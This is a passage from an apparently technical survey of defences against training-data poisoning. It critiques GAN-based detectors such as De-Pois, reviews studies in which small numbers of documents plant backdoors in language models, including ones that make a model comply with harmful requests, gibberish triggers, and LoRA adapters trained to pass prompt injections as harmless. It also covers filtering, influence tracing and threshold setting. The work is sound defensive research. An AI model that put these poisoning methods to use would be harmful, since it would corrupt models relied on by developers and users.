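Those averages are less impressive than they sound. The paper does not define which class is "positive", and this determines what recall and F1 mean. With 20% trusted data, the figures for the clean-label and regression attacks fit together only if "positive" means clean and five-sixths of the test points are clean. Recall is then the share of clean points that De-Pois keeps, and the detection rate $d$ follows from

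$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{5}{6}\,\text{recall} + \tfrac{1}{6}\,d, \qquad d = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{5}{6}\,\text{recall}}{\tfrac{1}{6}}.$$

This recalculation gives a detection rate of about 52% for the clean-label attack and 13% for the regression attack. The paper does not report either figure, and both would be wrong if the assumption about "positive" is wrong. The published figures for pGAN do not fit that assumption, so the recalculation does not give a detection rate for that attack.

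The next table shows how averages can be high even when so much poison remains in the data. It describes three hypothetical detectors, each tested on 500 clean points and 100 poisoned ones.

| Clean points flagged | Poisoned points flagged | Accuracy | F1 with clean as positive | F1 with poison as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.3% | 90.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | 90.0% | 94.2% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 95 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 92.7% |

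A detector that labels every point clean has 83% accuracy and an F1 of 91% for the clean class. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) also warns that even a poor detector can have high accuracy when most samples are clean. It focuses instead on precision, recall and F1 for the poisoned class.

De-Pois does worse with less trusted data. *SAGE* notes that accuracy and F1 fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 when the trusted share shrank from 20% to 0.5%, or from 10,000 images to 250 on CIFAR-10. If the test mixture was the same, flagging nothing would give an accuracy higher than 0.7.

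Poison in the trusted set is also harmful, partly because it lowers the cut-off. Suppose 5% of the trusted CIFAR-10 images were poisoned and each scored −1.5. The average would fall to −0.62 and the standard deviation would rise to 0.29, which would move the cut-off from −0.99 to −1.18. A poisoned image with a score of −1.1 would then pass. The GANs would also learn from the poisoned images and might come to treat them as normal, an effect this example leaves out.

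Meta-Sift cannot easily supply a trusted set as large as the one De-Pois uses by default. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), an earlier version of the Meta-Sift paper, estimates that the method can reliably select about 5% of a dataset. For CIFAR-10, that would be 2,500 images, a quarter of the De-Pois default.

De-Pois also fails against an attacker who knows how it works, as Anani and colleagues showed on MNIST.

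### pGAN: poison made by a GAN

The pGAN attack is a demanding test for a detector because it limits how unusual each poisoned point looks. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, added a third network, a classifier $C$, to a conditional GAN. The three networks train together on the objective

$$\min_G \max_{D,C}\; \alpha V(D,G) + (1-\alpha) W(C,G).$$

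$V$ is the usual GAN objective, which rewards the generator for realistic examples. $W$ is the negative of the classifier's loss on a mixture of real and generated data, so it rewards the generator for examples that damage the classifier. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two. At $\alpha = 1$, pGAN is an ordinary conditional GAN and its output is harmless. Lower values generally make the poison more damaging but easier to detect.

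Muñoz-González and colleagues tested whether the nearest-neighbour outlier filter of Paudice and colleagues could detect poisoned points among handwritten 3s and 5s. They set the filter to keep 95% of genuine digits. For every value of $\alpha$ from 0.1 upwards, it rejected a smaller share of the poisoned points than of the genuine digits. The generator's points were concentrated in the most typical region of the data, whereas real handwriting includes odd examples. Removing the most unusual points would therefore have increased the share of poison in the remaining data.

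The damage was moderate unless the attacker controlled much of one class. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and a poisoning rate of 40%, the error rose from 2.5% to just over 12%. All of the poison carried the label 5, so about four-fifths of the points labeled 5 were poisoned. On all ten digits, a poisoning rate of 4% raised the share of 3s misclassified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while overall error increased only slightly. Even that rate would mean poisoning about 40% of the 5s if the classes were equal in size. Limiting contributors within each class, as recommended earlier, would make both attacks harder.

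Poison from pGAN must differ from genuine data to do harm, so a discriminator can in principle tell them apart. The discriminator in pGAN trains on the poison, but the mimic model in De-Pois trains only on trusted data and imitations made by its own generator. Its training therefore doesn't target the particular differences that make pGAN's output harmful.

### One discriminator for each class

De-Pois uses one critic for all classes. Smutny (2025) tried a simpler design on MNIST, with a separate GAN for each digit. Each GAN trained on 1,000 clean images of its digit, and its discriminator then audited new images with the same label. Smutny suggests using these auditors for a developer's most sensitive classes, such as stop signs in a driving system.

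The first test was for wrong labels. Each discriminator scored 500 images of its own digit and 4,500 images of other digits. The discriminator for 0 clearly separated 0s from the other digits. Most of the others, including the one for 5, were less accurate but still useful. The discriminator for 4 failed because 1s and 9s scored higher than real 4s.

Smutny attributes this to the similar shapes of 1, 4 and 9. The training method probably also contributes. The discriminator learns to separate real 4s from a generator's attempts at 4s, but is never trained to reject a real 9. A neat 9 may resemble a real 4 more than the generator's poor imitations do. De-Pois could have a similar weakness, since ordinary conditional training doesn't include real 9s labelled as 4s either. For finding wrong labels, it may be simpler to train an ordinary classifier on the trusted digits, since it learns directly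 to tell a 4 from a 9.

The second test used 2,000 correctly labelled images of each digit, half of them altered. Smutny set each threshold at the average score of a separate group of clean images. The discriminators detected every altered image once the alteration strength reached 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit. With the threshold at zero, they detected few altered images below a strength of 0.1.

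But a threshold at the average flags about half of all clean images if their scores are distributed symmetrically. At that false positive rate, flagging images at random would catch half of the poisoned ones. Smutny considers false alarms a minor problem because a person can review the flagged images. In a class of 6,000 images with 60 poisoned, though, the reviewer would receive about 3,030 images, only 2% of them poisoned. A threshold like the one in De-Pois would flag far fewer clean images but miss weaker alterations.

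The alterations were also stronger than those in many clean-label attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a strength of 0.2 is 51 steps on a 255-step scale, while the three attacks without triggers in *SAGE* used limits of 8 to 22 steps. In a separate test, Smutny found that even alterations of strength 0.01 could affect a classifier trained on enough of them. The discriminators are therefore unreliable for some alterations that can affect a classifier, and Smutny recommends them only as a first layer alongside other methods.

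The discriminator's scores may be more useful for checking image quality than for detecting poisoned points. A low score can point to a blurred image, a hidden object or an unusual example, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Removing all such images would make the dataset less varied, so a person still has to decide which ones to keep.

### When the data change over time

A fixed cut-off relies on clean data continuing to look the same. If a factory replaces its cameras, every new photograph may be slightly brighter, and a detector trained on the old photographs may flag them all. Retraining the detector on the new photographs would stop the false alarms, but would also train it to accept any poisoned ones among them.

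*Counter-adversarial training data distribution validation* (2026) proposes a modified conditional GAN as what it calls a partial answer. The generator learns both to make samples that the discriminator accepts and to make samples that would cause the largest prediction error in a classifier trained on them. At the same time, the discriminator learns to detect these samples. The method has one version for support vector machines and another for classifiers in general.

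This is similar to the competition in pGAN, but the defender keeps the discriminator instead of the generator. An ordinary discriminator can respond to any difference from the old data. One trained against harmful samples should respond more to changes that would damage the classifier and less to harmless changes, such as brighter photographs. The separation cannot be perfect, because a natural change can also increase a classifier's error. The method seems better suited to availability attacks than to backdoors. A backdoor need not raise the error on ordinary inputs, so training a generator to find the largest error does not specifically train it to produce backdoors.

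### What a GAN adds to simpler detectors

A GAN can learn complicated patterns in raw data and judge an input and its label together, without needing a model trained on the suspect data. After training, scoring a new point takes a single pass through the critic, which suits a service that receives data continuously. However, De-Pois requires the defender to train two GANs, check both for collapse, and collect far more trusted data than other detectors need. The table shows the approximate number of verified images for a dataset with ten classes.

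| Detector | Verified images |
|---|---|
| De-Pois, on CIFAR-10 | 10,000 |
| Ten single-class discriminators, as in Smutny | 10,000, plus some to set thresholds |
| SCR | 300 |
| *SAGE* | 22, including 2 known to be poisoned |
| Telltale | None |

A defender with 10,000 verified CIFAR-10 images could instead train the classifier on those alone. That classifier would probably be less accurate than one trained on all 50,000, but poison in the unverified images could not affect it. De-Pois is worth using only if the unverified images it keeps improve the classifier more than the remaining poison harms it.

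The detector in *SAGE* uses no GAN. It computes features with a network trained on a separate image collection, and compares each suspect image with 20 verified clean images and 2 verified poisoned ones. If $s_j$ is the similarity to verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, the score is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}.$$

The defender removes images with a score of at least 0.5. The number $\tau$ controls how much the most similar images dominate the score. Suppose $\tau$ is 13 and a suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned images and 0.6 to all the clean ones. Its score is 0.83, so the defender removes it. If the similarities were 0.8 to the poisoned images and 0.7 to the clean ones, the score would be 0.27 and the defender would keep the image.

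This method found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in each of three clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 and reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, 35% to 51% of them clean. Training the feature network took about 30 minutes, and screening 50,000 images took 4 minutes. The method was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, whose success rates fell from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. It found only about half of the poisoned images on Tiny ImageNet.

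The two verified poisoned images make the task much easier, but a defender may not have them. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, an expert would have to examine about 200 randomly chosen images to find two, and would have to recognise alterations that most people miss. The results show that a defender who has found even a few poisoned images can use them in a much simpler detector, but they do not prove that *SAGE* is better than De-Pois, because it was not tested directly against it.

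For most defenders, a GAN is not the first detector to try. It becomes more attractive when the defender has a large, varied set of trusted data, new data arrive continuously, and no good feature network exists for that kind of data. Before relying on a GAN, the defender should add known poisoned points to a separate copy of the data and measure the detection rate and false positive rate instead of overall accuracy.

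GANs can also be useful without flagging individual points. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) trains one on the suspect data, with no trusted set, and uses it to clean every training image. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without revealing their data, a generator can supply the examples needed to test their contributions.

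## Screening training text for language models

Many of the detectors described so far sort the data by class, train a temporary model on it and look for points that stand out within a class. This is hard with the training data for a large language model. Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in up to billions of documents, mostly web pages. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of instructions and answers.

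Pre-training documents have no class labels. The defender also doesn't know what harm to look for, because an attacker might want the model to write insecure code, repeat a medical falsehood, favour one company or stop refusing dangerous requests. Few developers could afford to train a temporary model, use it to flag documents, remove them and train again, because a temporary model of the same size would cost as much to train as the real one.

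False alarms are also harder to handle at this scale. In a billion documents, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about a million clean ones, too many for people to read. The developer could discard them all and lose only 0.1% of the data, but the discarded text might be mainly on rare subjects or in less common languages, because such text often differs from the rest of the data.

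### Why GANs are little used for text

A GAN can learn to make images because pixel values are continuous. The discriminator's gradient shows how a slight change to each pixel would raise the score, and training adjusts the generator to make that change. A text generator computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. If "cat" has a probability of 0.60 and "dog" 0.40, and the generator picks the more likely token, then raising "dog" to 0.41 leaves both the text and the discriminator's score unchanged, so the generator has no gradient to train on.

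Researchers have tried using the discriminator's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, but this makes training noisy. They have also tried giving the discriminator the generator's probabilities for each token instead of the chosen tokens, but this makes generated text easy to recognise, since real text consists of definite tokens.

Ordinary language models do the work instead. They learn by predicting the next token, which needs no discriminator, and they can measure how surprising any text is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

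$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_t$ after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. High perplexity can reveal gibberish but not a fluent lie. A defender can also ask a language model to review documents or rewrite them.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

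*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and twice as much. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and ran each combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.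 They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Smaller experiments had similar results. In a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a trigger made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues also used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

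The results do not show that 250 documents could compromise a finished commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviours may require more poisoned documents. The team put the documents straight into the training data, bypassing any filter that might have removed them. They also did not test whether the pre-training backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

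Even so, a defender should plan for an absolute number of poisoned documents rather than a percentage. Checking a random sample will not help much, since a sample of a million documents from a billion would miss all 250 poisoned ones about 78% of the time.

### Medical misinformation

Some poisoned text needs no trigger because the attacker wants the model to repeat a falsehood to everyone. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, a team led by Eric Oermann at NYU Langone added medical misinformation to The Pile, a public collection of training text. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data increased harmful completions by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

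Oermann's team also built a screen that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the established links between them, such as which drug treats which disease. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful material, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. The reported F1 score was 85.7%, close to the 86.3% those two figures imply.

Harmful material is probably rarer in ordinary use, which would raise the share of false alarms. If the ratio of harmless to harmful items were ten times higher and the screen's error rates stayed the same, only about 30% of its flags would be correct. The screen examines a model's answers rather than its training documents, so it can protect users when nobody can inspect the training data, but it cannot identify the source of a falsehood. It also works only in fields that have a reliable database of facts.

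### A screening procedure

No single check covers all these attacks, so developers have to combine several. It makes sense to run the fastest ones first, because they reduce the amount of text the slower ones must process.

| Step | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source checks | Altered files, suspicious sites, text added by strangers | Poison from a source the developer trusts | Low, if the developer has kept records |
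| Filters and deduplication | Spam, gibberish, repeated documents | Fluent text on otherwise different pages | Low per document |
| Word statistics | Rare triggers, words tied to one kind of answer | Poison in ordinary wording | Low, since it only requires counting |
| Review by a language model | Harmful content, strange instructions | Examples that look harmless one at a time | Up to about a third of the cost of training |
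| Per-example influence | Examples behind a bad output | Behaviour that nobody has noticed | High, since it may need a gradient for every example |
| Behavioural tests after training | Backdoors and biases that the tests set off | Triggers and tasks outside the tests | From minutes of computing to millions of test responses |

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it on existing text. Screening all the training text once with a model as large as the one being trained would therefore add about a third to the training computation. A screening model a tenth of that size would add about 3%.

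### What ordinary web filters remove

Developers already filter web pages for quality. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much poison this filtering removes. The study looked at comment sections, where people can add text to pages they do not own. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers replaced comments in stored copies of web pages with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, a public training set. Each percentage below applies to the pages that passed the previous stage.

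| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The added text survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The last three stages removed about 95% of the affected pages, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. The same pages passed these stages 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with the altered comments. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because the comments appeared on pages that were otherwise different. Comparing paragraphs instead of whole documents might catch repeated comments, although an attacker could vary the wording.

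A share of 0.13% would still be about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The 0.13% figure is an estimate for an attacker who tries every page, and it may be too high because some sites block automated comments. Other developers' filters may give different results.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims, because a good rewrite keeps the meaning of a text even when it is false.

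Graf and colleagues suggest several source checks but did not test them. A developer could remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find newly added text. These checks would not stop Poison Fountain, where the site's owner supplies the poison, but the per-website limits described earlier would reduce its effect.

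Later training may undo some of the effect of poisoned text. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, while a clean model did so in 52.5%. After both models were fine-tuned on clean instructions, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. These models are very small by current standards, and a backdoor may last longer than a mild preference.

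### Word statistics and review by a language model

A simple statistical test compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a trusted reference set of similar size:

$$r(w) = \frac{\text{count of } w \text{ in the suspect data}}{\max(1,\ \text{count of } w \text{ in the reference data})}.$$

A common word that appears 900 times in the suspect data and 850 times in the reference has a ratio of 1.06. An invented trigger word that appears 250 times in the suspect data and never in the reference has a ratio of 250. The defender can also look for odd associations. If 2% of all answers are hostile, but 38 of the 40 answers to prompts containing a particular name are hostile, someone should read those 40 examples.

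In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge on fine-tuning data. The judge read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes and then removed every example that matched one. On a standard backdoor dataset with an invented trigger word, both methods caught every poisoned example. The word filter flagged none of the clean examples, and the judge flagged 6% of them.

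Neither method worked on a subtler kind of poison. Draganov and colleagues had a language model write short answers to ordinary questions under hidden instructions to love a particular person, country or religion. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject. The remaining answers looked harmless, but models fine-tuned on them still picked up the preference. The two methods flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about as often as they flagged clean ones, even when the judge received a full description of the attack.

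Activation clustering and spectral signatures, applied to features from a separate language model, also failed. Having another model rewrite every answer helped somewhat. When asked to name a favourite, GPT-4.1 chose Ronald Reagan 80% of the time after training on one poisoned dataset and 60% after training on the rewritten version.

This attack is much harder to carry out than adding a few hundred documents to the web. The main datasets contained only poisoned examples. In mixed datasets, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number, unlike with the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. The greatest risk therefore comes from a source that provides a large share of the dataset, whether a supplier or a model that writes synthetic training data. Knowing where the data came from is more useful here than reading each example.

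Smaller amounts of poison can also pass as normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones in a mathematics dataset. The researchers tried three anomaly detectors for text, set to flag about 2% of the examples, and a language-model judge. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, although flagging 2% at random would have caught about two. The poisoned examples were well written and on topic, so they had few unusual features to detect.

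### Tracing a bad output to its source

If a trained model produces something harmful, the developer can try to find the examples responsible. An influence function estimates how the output would change if the developer retrained the model without a given example. Let $g_{\text{out}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the harmful output, $g_i$ the gradient of the loss on training example $i$, $n$ the number of examples and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Removing example $i$ changes the loss on the harmful output by about

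$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_{\text{out}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_i.$$

A large positive value means the output would become less likely without the example. If $H$ is the identity matrix and $g_{\text{out}}$ is (2,1), an example with gradient (3,1) scores $7/n$ and one with gradient (1,−2) scores zero. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers use approximations.

These methods have had mixed results. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a test with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of them poisoned with a two-letter trigger. Methods based on parameter gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method that used gradients of the model's internal features identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. However, it needed an example of the harmful behaviour to start from, which a defender who has never seen the trigger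 take effect will not have.

Pre-training data are harder to trace. In a controlled test in *Under the Influence* (2026), the documents with the highest influence scores were relevant on average but did not always have the property the researchers were looking for. A developer can use influence scores to decide which documents to read first, but should not delete documents based on a score alone.

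### Poisoned adapters

Many people customise a language model by downloading an adapter, a small file of changes to the model's parameters. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a parameter matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the narrow dimension is 16, the adapter stores less than 1% as many numbers as $W$ contains. That is still enough for a backdoor.

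Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognise prompt injections, inputs meant to override a model's instructions. Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. The poisoned examples trained the adapters to label any injection harmless if it began with a reference to a certain internet standard.

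| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 31% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 25 | 100% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 95% throughout. The figures for 15 and 20 examples are averages over three runs, and results near 20 varied considerably between runs. Five examples are not a safe limit for other models, because on a model with 7 billion parameters, five gave an attack success rate of 58%, and the backdoor was fully effective by 15.

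Lelle also tested two ways to detect a backdoored adapter without its training data. The behavioural test puts 21 phrases in front of known injections and checks whether any phrase makes the adapter miss unusually many. It separated all 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, even without the exact trigger, as long as some phrases mentioned similar standards. Without such phrases, it found 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the statistic. The other test looks for unusual variation in the size of the parameter changes. It worked perfectly on the smaller model but poorly on the larger one, where its AUC was 0.65.

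Four clean adapters are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even if the true rate were 50%, a test would flag none of the four about 6% of the time. The phrases also have to resemble the trigger, and an attacker can choose a trigger the defender is unlikely to try.

### Testing a fine-tuned model

A defender who has the original model can compare its behaviour before and after fine-tuning. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, used this approach on poison without a trigger. In their experiments, an attacker had added 10, 30 or 50 examples to 1,000 clean ones so that the model would insert certain words whenever it performed one kind of task, such as writing verse. The test has two stages:

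1. Give both models prompts from 141 tasks and compare their probabilities for each next token. Select the three tasks with the largest average difference.
2. Generate 90 responses per task with each model. Flag the fine-tuned model if a new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its responses but in none of the original model's.

The first stage measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

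$$\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q \parallel m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two models' token probabilities and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Identical probabilities give zero. If only two tokens are possible, and the original model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 while the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5 each, the result is about 0.10.

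The test identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models. Many of the attacks it missed had hardly worked. Of the 53 attacks that inserted their content in at least 60% of responses, it identified the right task for 45. It also flagged one of the 30 clean models. That model had learned to write "make sure" in many of its summaries. Generating the fine-tuned model's responses for one task took a little over two minutes on a high-end GPU.

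The first stage is necessary because fine-tuning introduces harmless behaviors too. When Sun and colleagues applied the second stage to all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. But the first stage can also miss the poisoned task. When the clean training data came from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the full test identified the poisoned task in at most 2 of 12 models, down from 8. Selecting ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8, but the second stage then needed about three times as much computation. The poisoned task must also be on the defender's list. When the list omitted it, the test classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

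If the attack uses a trigger, the defender can try to find it by brute force. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tested several ways of recovering triggers. The simplest method added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the harmful behaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Methods that searched using gradients never found the true trigger. They found other strings that made the models misbehave, but such strings can also make unpoisoned models misbehave.

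A real defender could not expect the brute-force search to work as well as it did for Hughes and colleagues, who always included the true trigger among the candidates and put it in the position used in training. The search also requires about 3.6 million responses per model. Testing every pair of the candidate tokens would involve 576 million candidates, so the method is practical only for very short triggers.

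Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) argue in *BackFlush* that a backdoored model learns a second backdoor more easily than a clean model does. They use this to test for a backdoor without searching for its trigger. The defender invents a harmless backdoor, measures the loss of the suspect model and a clean model on examples of it, and flags the suspect model if its loss is lower by more than a set amount. The test takes the same time however many triggers are possible, but it requires a comparable model that is known to be clean. A developer who fine-tunes a trusted model already has one, but someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger may not have one.

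## Setting the threshold and treating flagged points

Most of the detectors described so far score each training point. The defender has to choose a cut-off beyond which a point is flagged as suspicious, and then decide what to do with the flagged points.

### How many flags are correct

Suppose 250 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2.5%. It flags about 238 poisoned images and 1,244 clean ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. About 12 poisoned images remain in the data. If $\pi$ is the poisoning rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of correct flags, or precision, is

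$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Precision is low here because there are 199 clean images for every poisoned one. A stricter cut-off raises precision but misses more poisoned images. The table is based on the assumption that clean and poisoned scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| False positive rate | Detection rate | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision | Poisoned images remaining | Flags if the data had no poison |
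|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 95% | 238 | 1,244 | 16% | 12 | 1,250 |
| 0.5% | 85% | 212 | 249 | 46% | 38 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 174 | 50 | 78% | 76 | 50 |

The strictest cut-off gives a reviewer the least work, but it leaves six times as much poison as the loosest. The Narcissus attack described earlier needed only 25 poisoned images, so a filter with a precision of 78% could still leave a working backdoor.

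The last column also shows that the number of flags is weak evidence of an attack. The loosest cut-off flags 1,482 points in the poisoned data and 1,250 in clean data. If the true false positive rate were 3% instead of 2.5%, it would flag 1,500 points in clean data alone.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* reports the same effect in an experiment with Semgrep, a tool that checks code against a list of known weaknesses. Among 1,200 samples, Semgrep's precision was 30% when 5% were poisoned, 54% at 10% and 80% at 20%. Its detection rate stayed between 58% and 62%. When no samples were poisoned, it flagged 91.

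Security researchers use the term "base-rate fallacy" for judging a detector by its false positive rate while ignoring how rare attacks are. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious commands, describes how this fallacy led the detector's developers to expect far fewer false alarms than they got. The paper still recommends accepting the false alarms and having analysts sort through the alerts, because a stricter setting could miss real attacks. That advice assumes analysts can recognise an attack on sight, but they often can't do this with poisoned images.

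### Setting a cut-off without labelled poison

A defender with labelled examples of the poison could choose the cut-off by trial, but most defenders have only clean examples, or none. Four rules for setting it are common, and the examples below assume that higher scores are more suspicious.

**Quantiles of trusted data.** The defender scores $n$ trusted images that the detector has not trained on and flags any new image that scores above the $k$-th highest of them. A new clean image from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, so the chance of flagging it is at most

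$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

With 100 trusted images and $k=2$, the false-alarm rate averages about 2% over many possible trusted sets. For any one set, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4%, or 120 to 2,700 false alarms in the worked example. Limiting the average rate to 0.1% requires at least 999 trusted images.

*Probe before You Talk* (2025) applied this rule to a detector of triggered prompts for language models. The cut-off was the 95th percentile of the scores of about 100 clean prompts. The false positive rate on other clean prompts was 5% to 8%, and the detector found at least 99% of the triggered ones. Skewed scores are not a problem for this rule, because it uses only their order. The rule fails when the trusted data differ from the data under inspection, as the false positive rates of RPP suggested. A cut-off also cannot be reused on a different dataset. For RPP, Lin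 and colleagues found a suitable value to be about 0.5 when classes were equal in size and 0.001 when they were most unequal.

De-Pois fits a normal distribution to the trusted scores and places the cut-off 1.96 standard deviations from their average. This needs fewer trusted images than estimating an extreme quantile, but how well it works depends on the shape of the score distribution. Suppose clean scores follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, with an average and a standard deviation of 1. The cut-off would then be 2.96, and 5.2% of clean images (about 2,580) would be falsely flagged, instead of the 2.5% expected under a normal distribution. If low scores were the suspicious ones, the cut-off would be −0.96, and the detector would flag nothing because exponential scores are never negative.

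**The median absolute deviation (MAD).** This is the median distance of the scores from their own median. The defender flags scores above

$$\text{median} + 1.96 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD},$$

where the factor 1.4826 makes the rule agree with the previous one when scores are normal. Its advantage is that a few extreme scores hardly affect it, so a defender can compute it from suspect data. For the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the median is 3 and the MAD is 1, which puts the cut-off at 5.9. The average and standard deviation would put it at about 107, and the outlier would pass.

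Skewed scores distort this rule's results more than the normal rule's. With the same exponential distribution, it flags 12% of clean images, or more than 6,000. Unequal class sizes also cause problems. A median over the whole dataset mostly reflects the largest classes, and a median within a small class can be wrong if an attacker controls half of that class.

With a **fixed removal budget**, the defender removes a set share of the data, such as the 5% with the highest scores. In the worked example this is 2,500 images, at least 2,250 of which are clean. The budget can also be too small. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a 5% budget on images paired with text, and the success rates of five attacks after retraining were still between 59% and 100%. A separate budget for each class, as in spectral signatures, also removes data from classes nobody has attacked.

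TraceGuard chooses the amount from the data instead. It ranks every example in five ways, and counts how many of the rankings place the example in their top 10%. For a candidate share $p$ of the data, $c$ is the average count inside the suspicious set minus the average count outside it. TraceGuard chooses the $p$ that maximises

$$p\,(c - 2),$$

provided that $c$ is at least 1. If the top 5% have a $c$ of 3.5 and the top 10% have a $c$ of 2.6, the values are 0.075 and 0.060, so TraceGuard starts with the top 5%. It then adjusts the set by looking for phrases that the suspicious examples share, or for a sudden drop in their scores.

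On the same five attacks, this reduced the success rate to 3.2% or less. But TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the data in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% in one that combined several sources. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, it missed the poison at all four rates they tried between 0 and 5%. An adaptive budget helps only if the scores separate poisoned data from clean data.

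No rule can perfectly separate clean from poisoned examples if their scores overlap. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that even after training, some clean examples have losses as low as those of poisoned ones.

### False positives in rare groups

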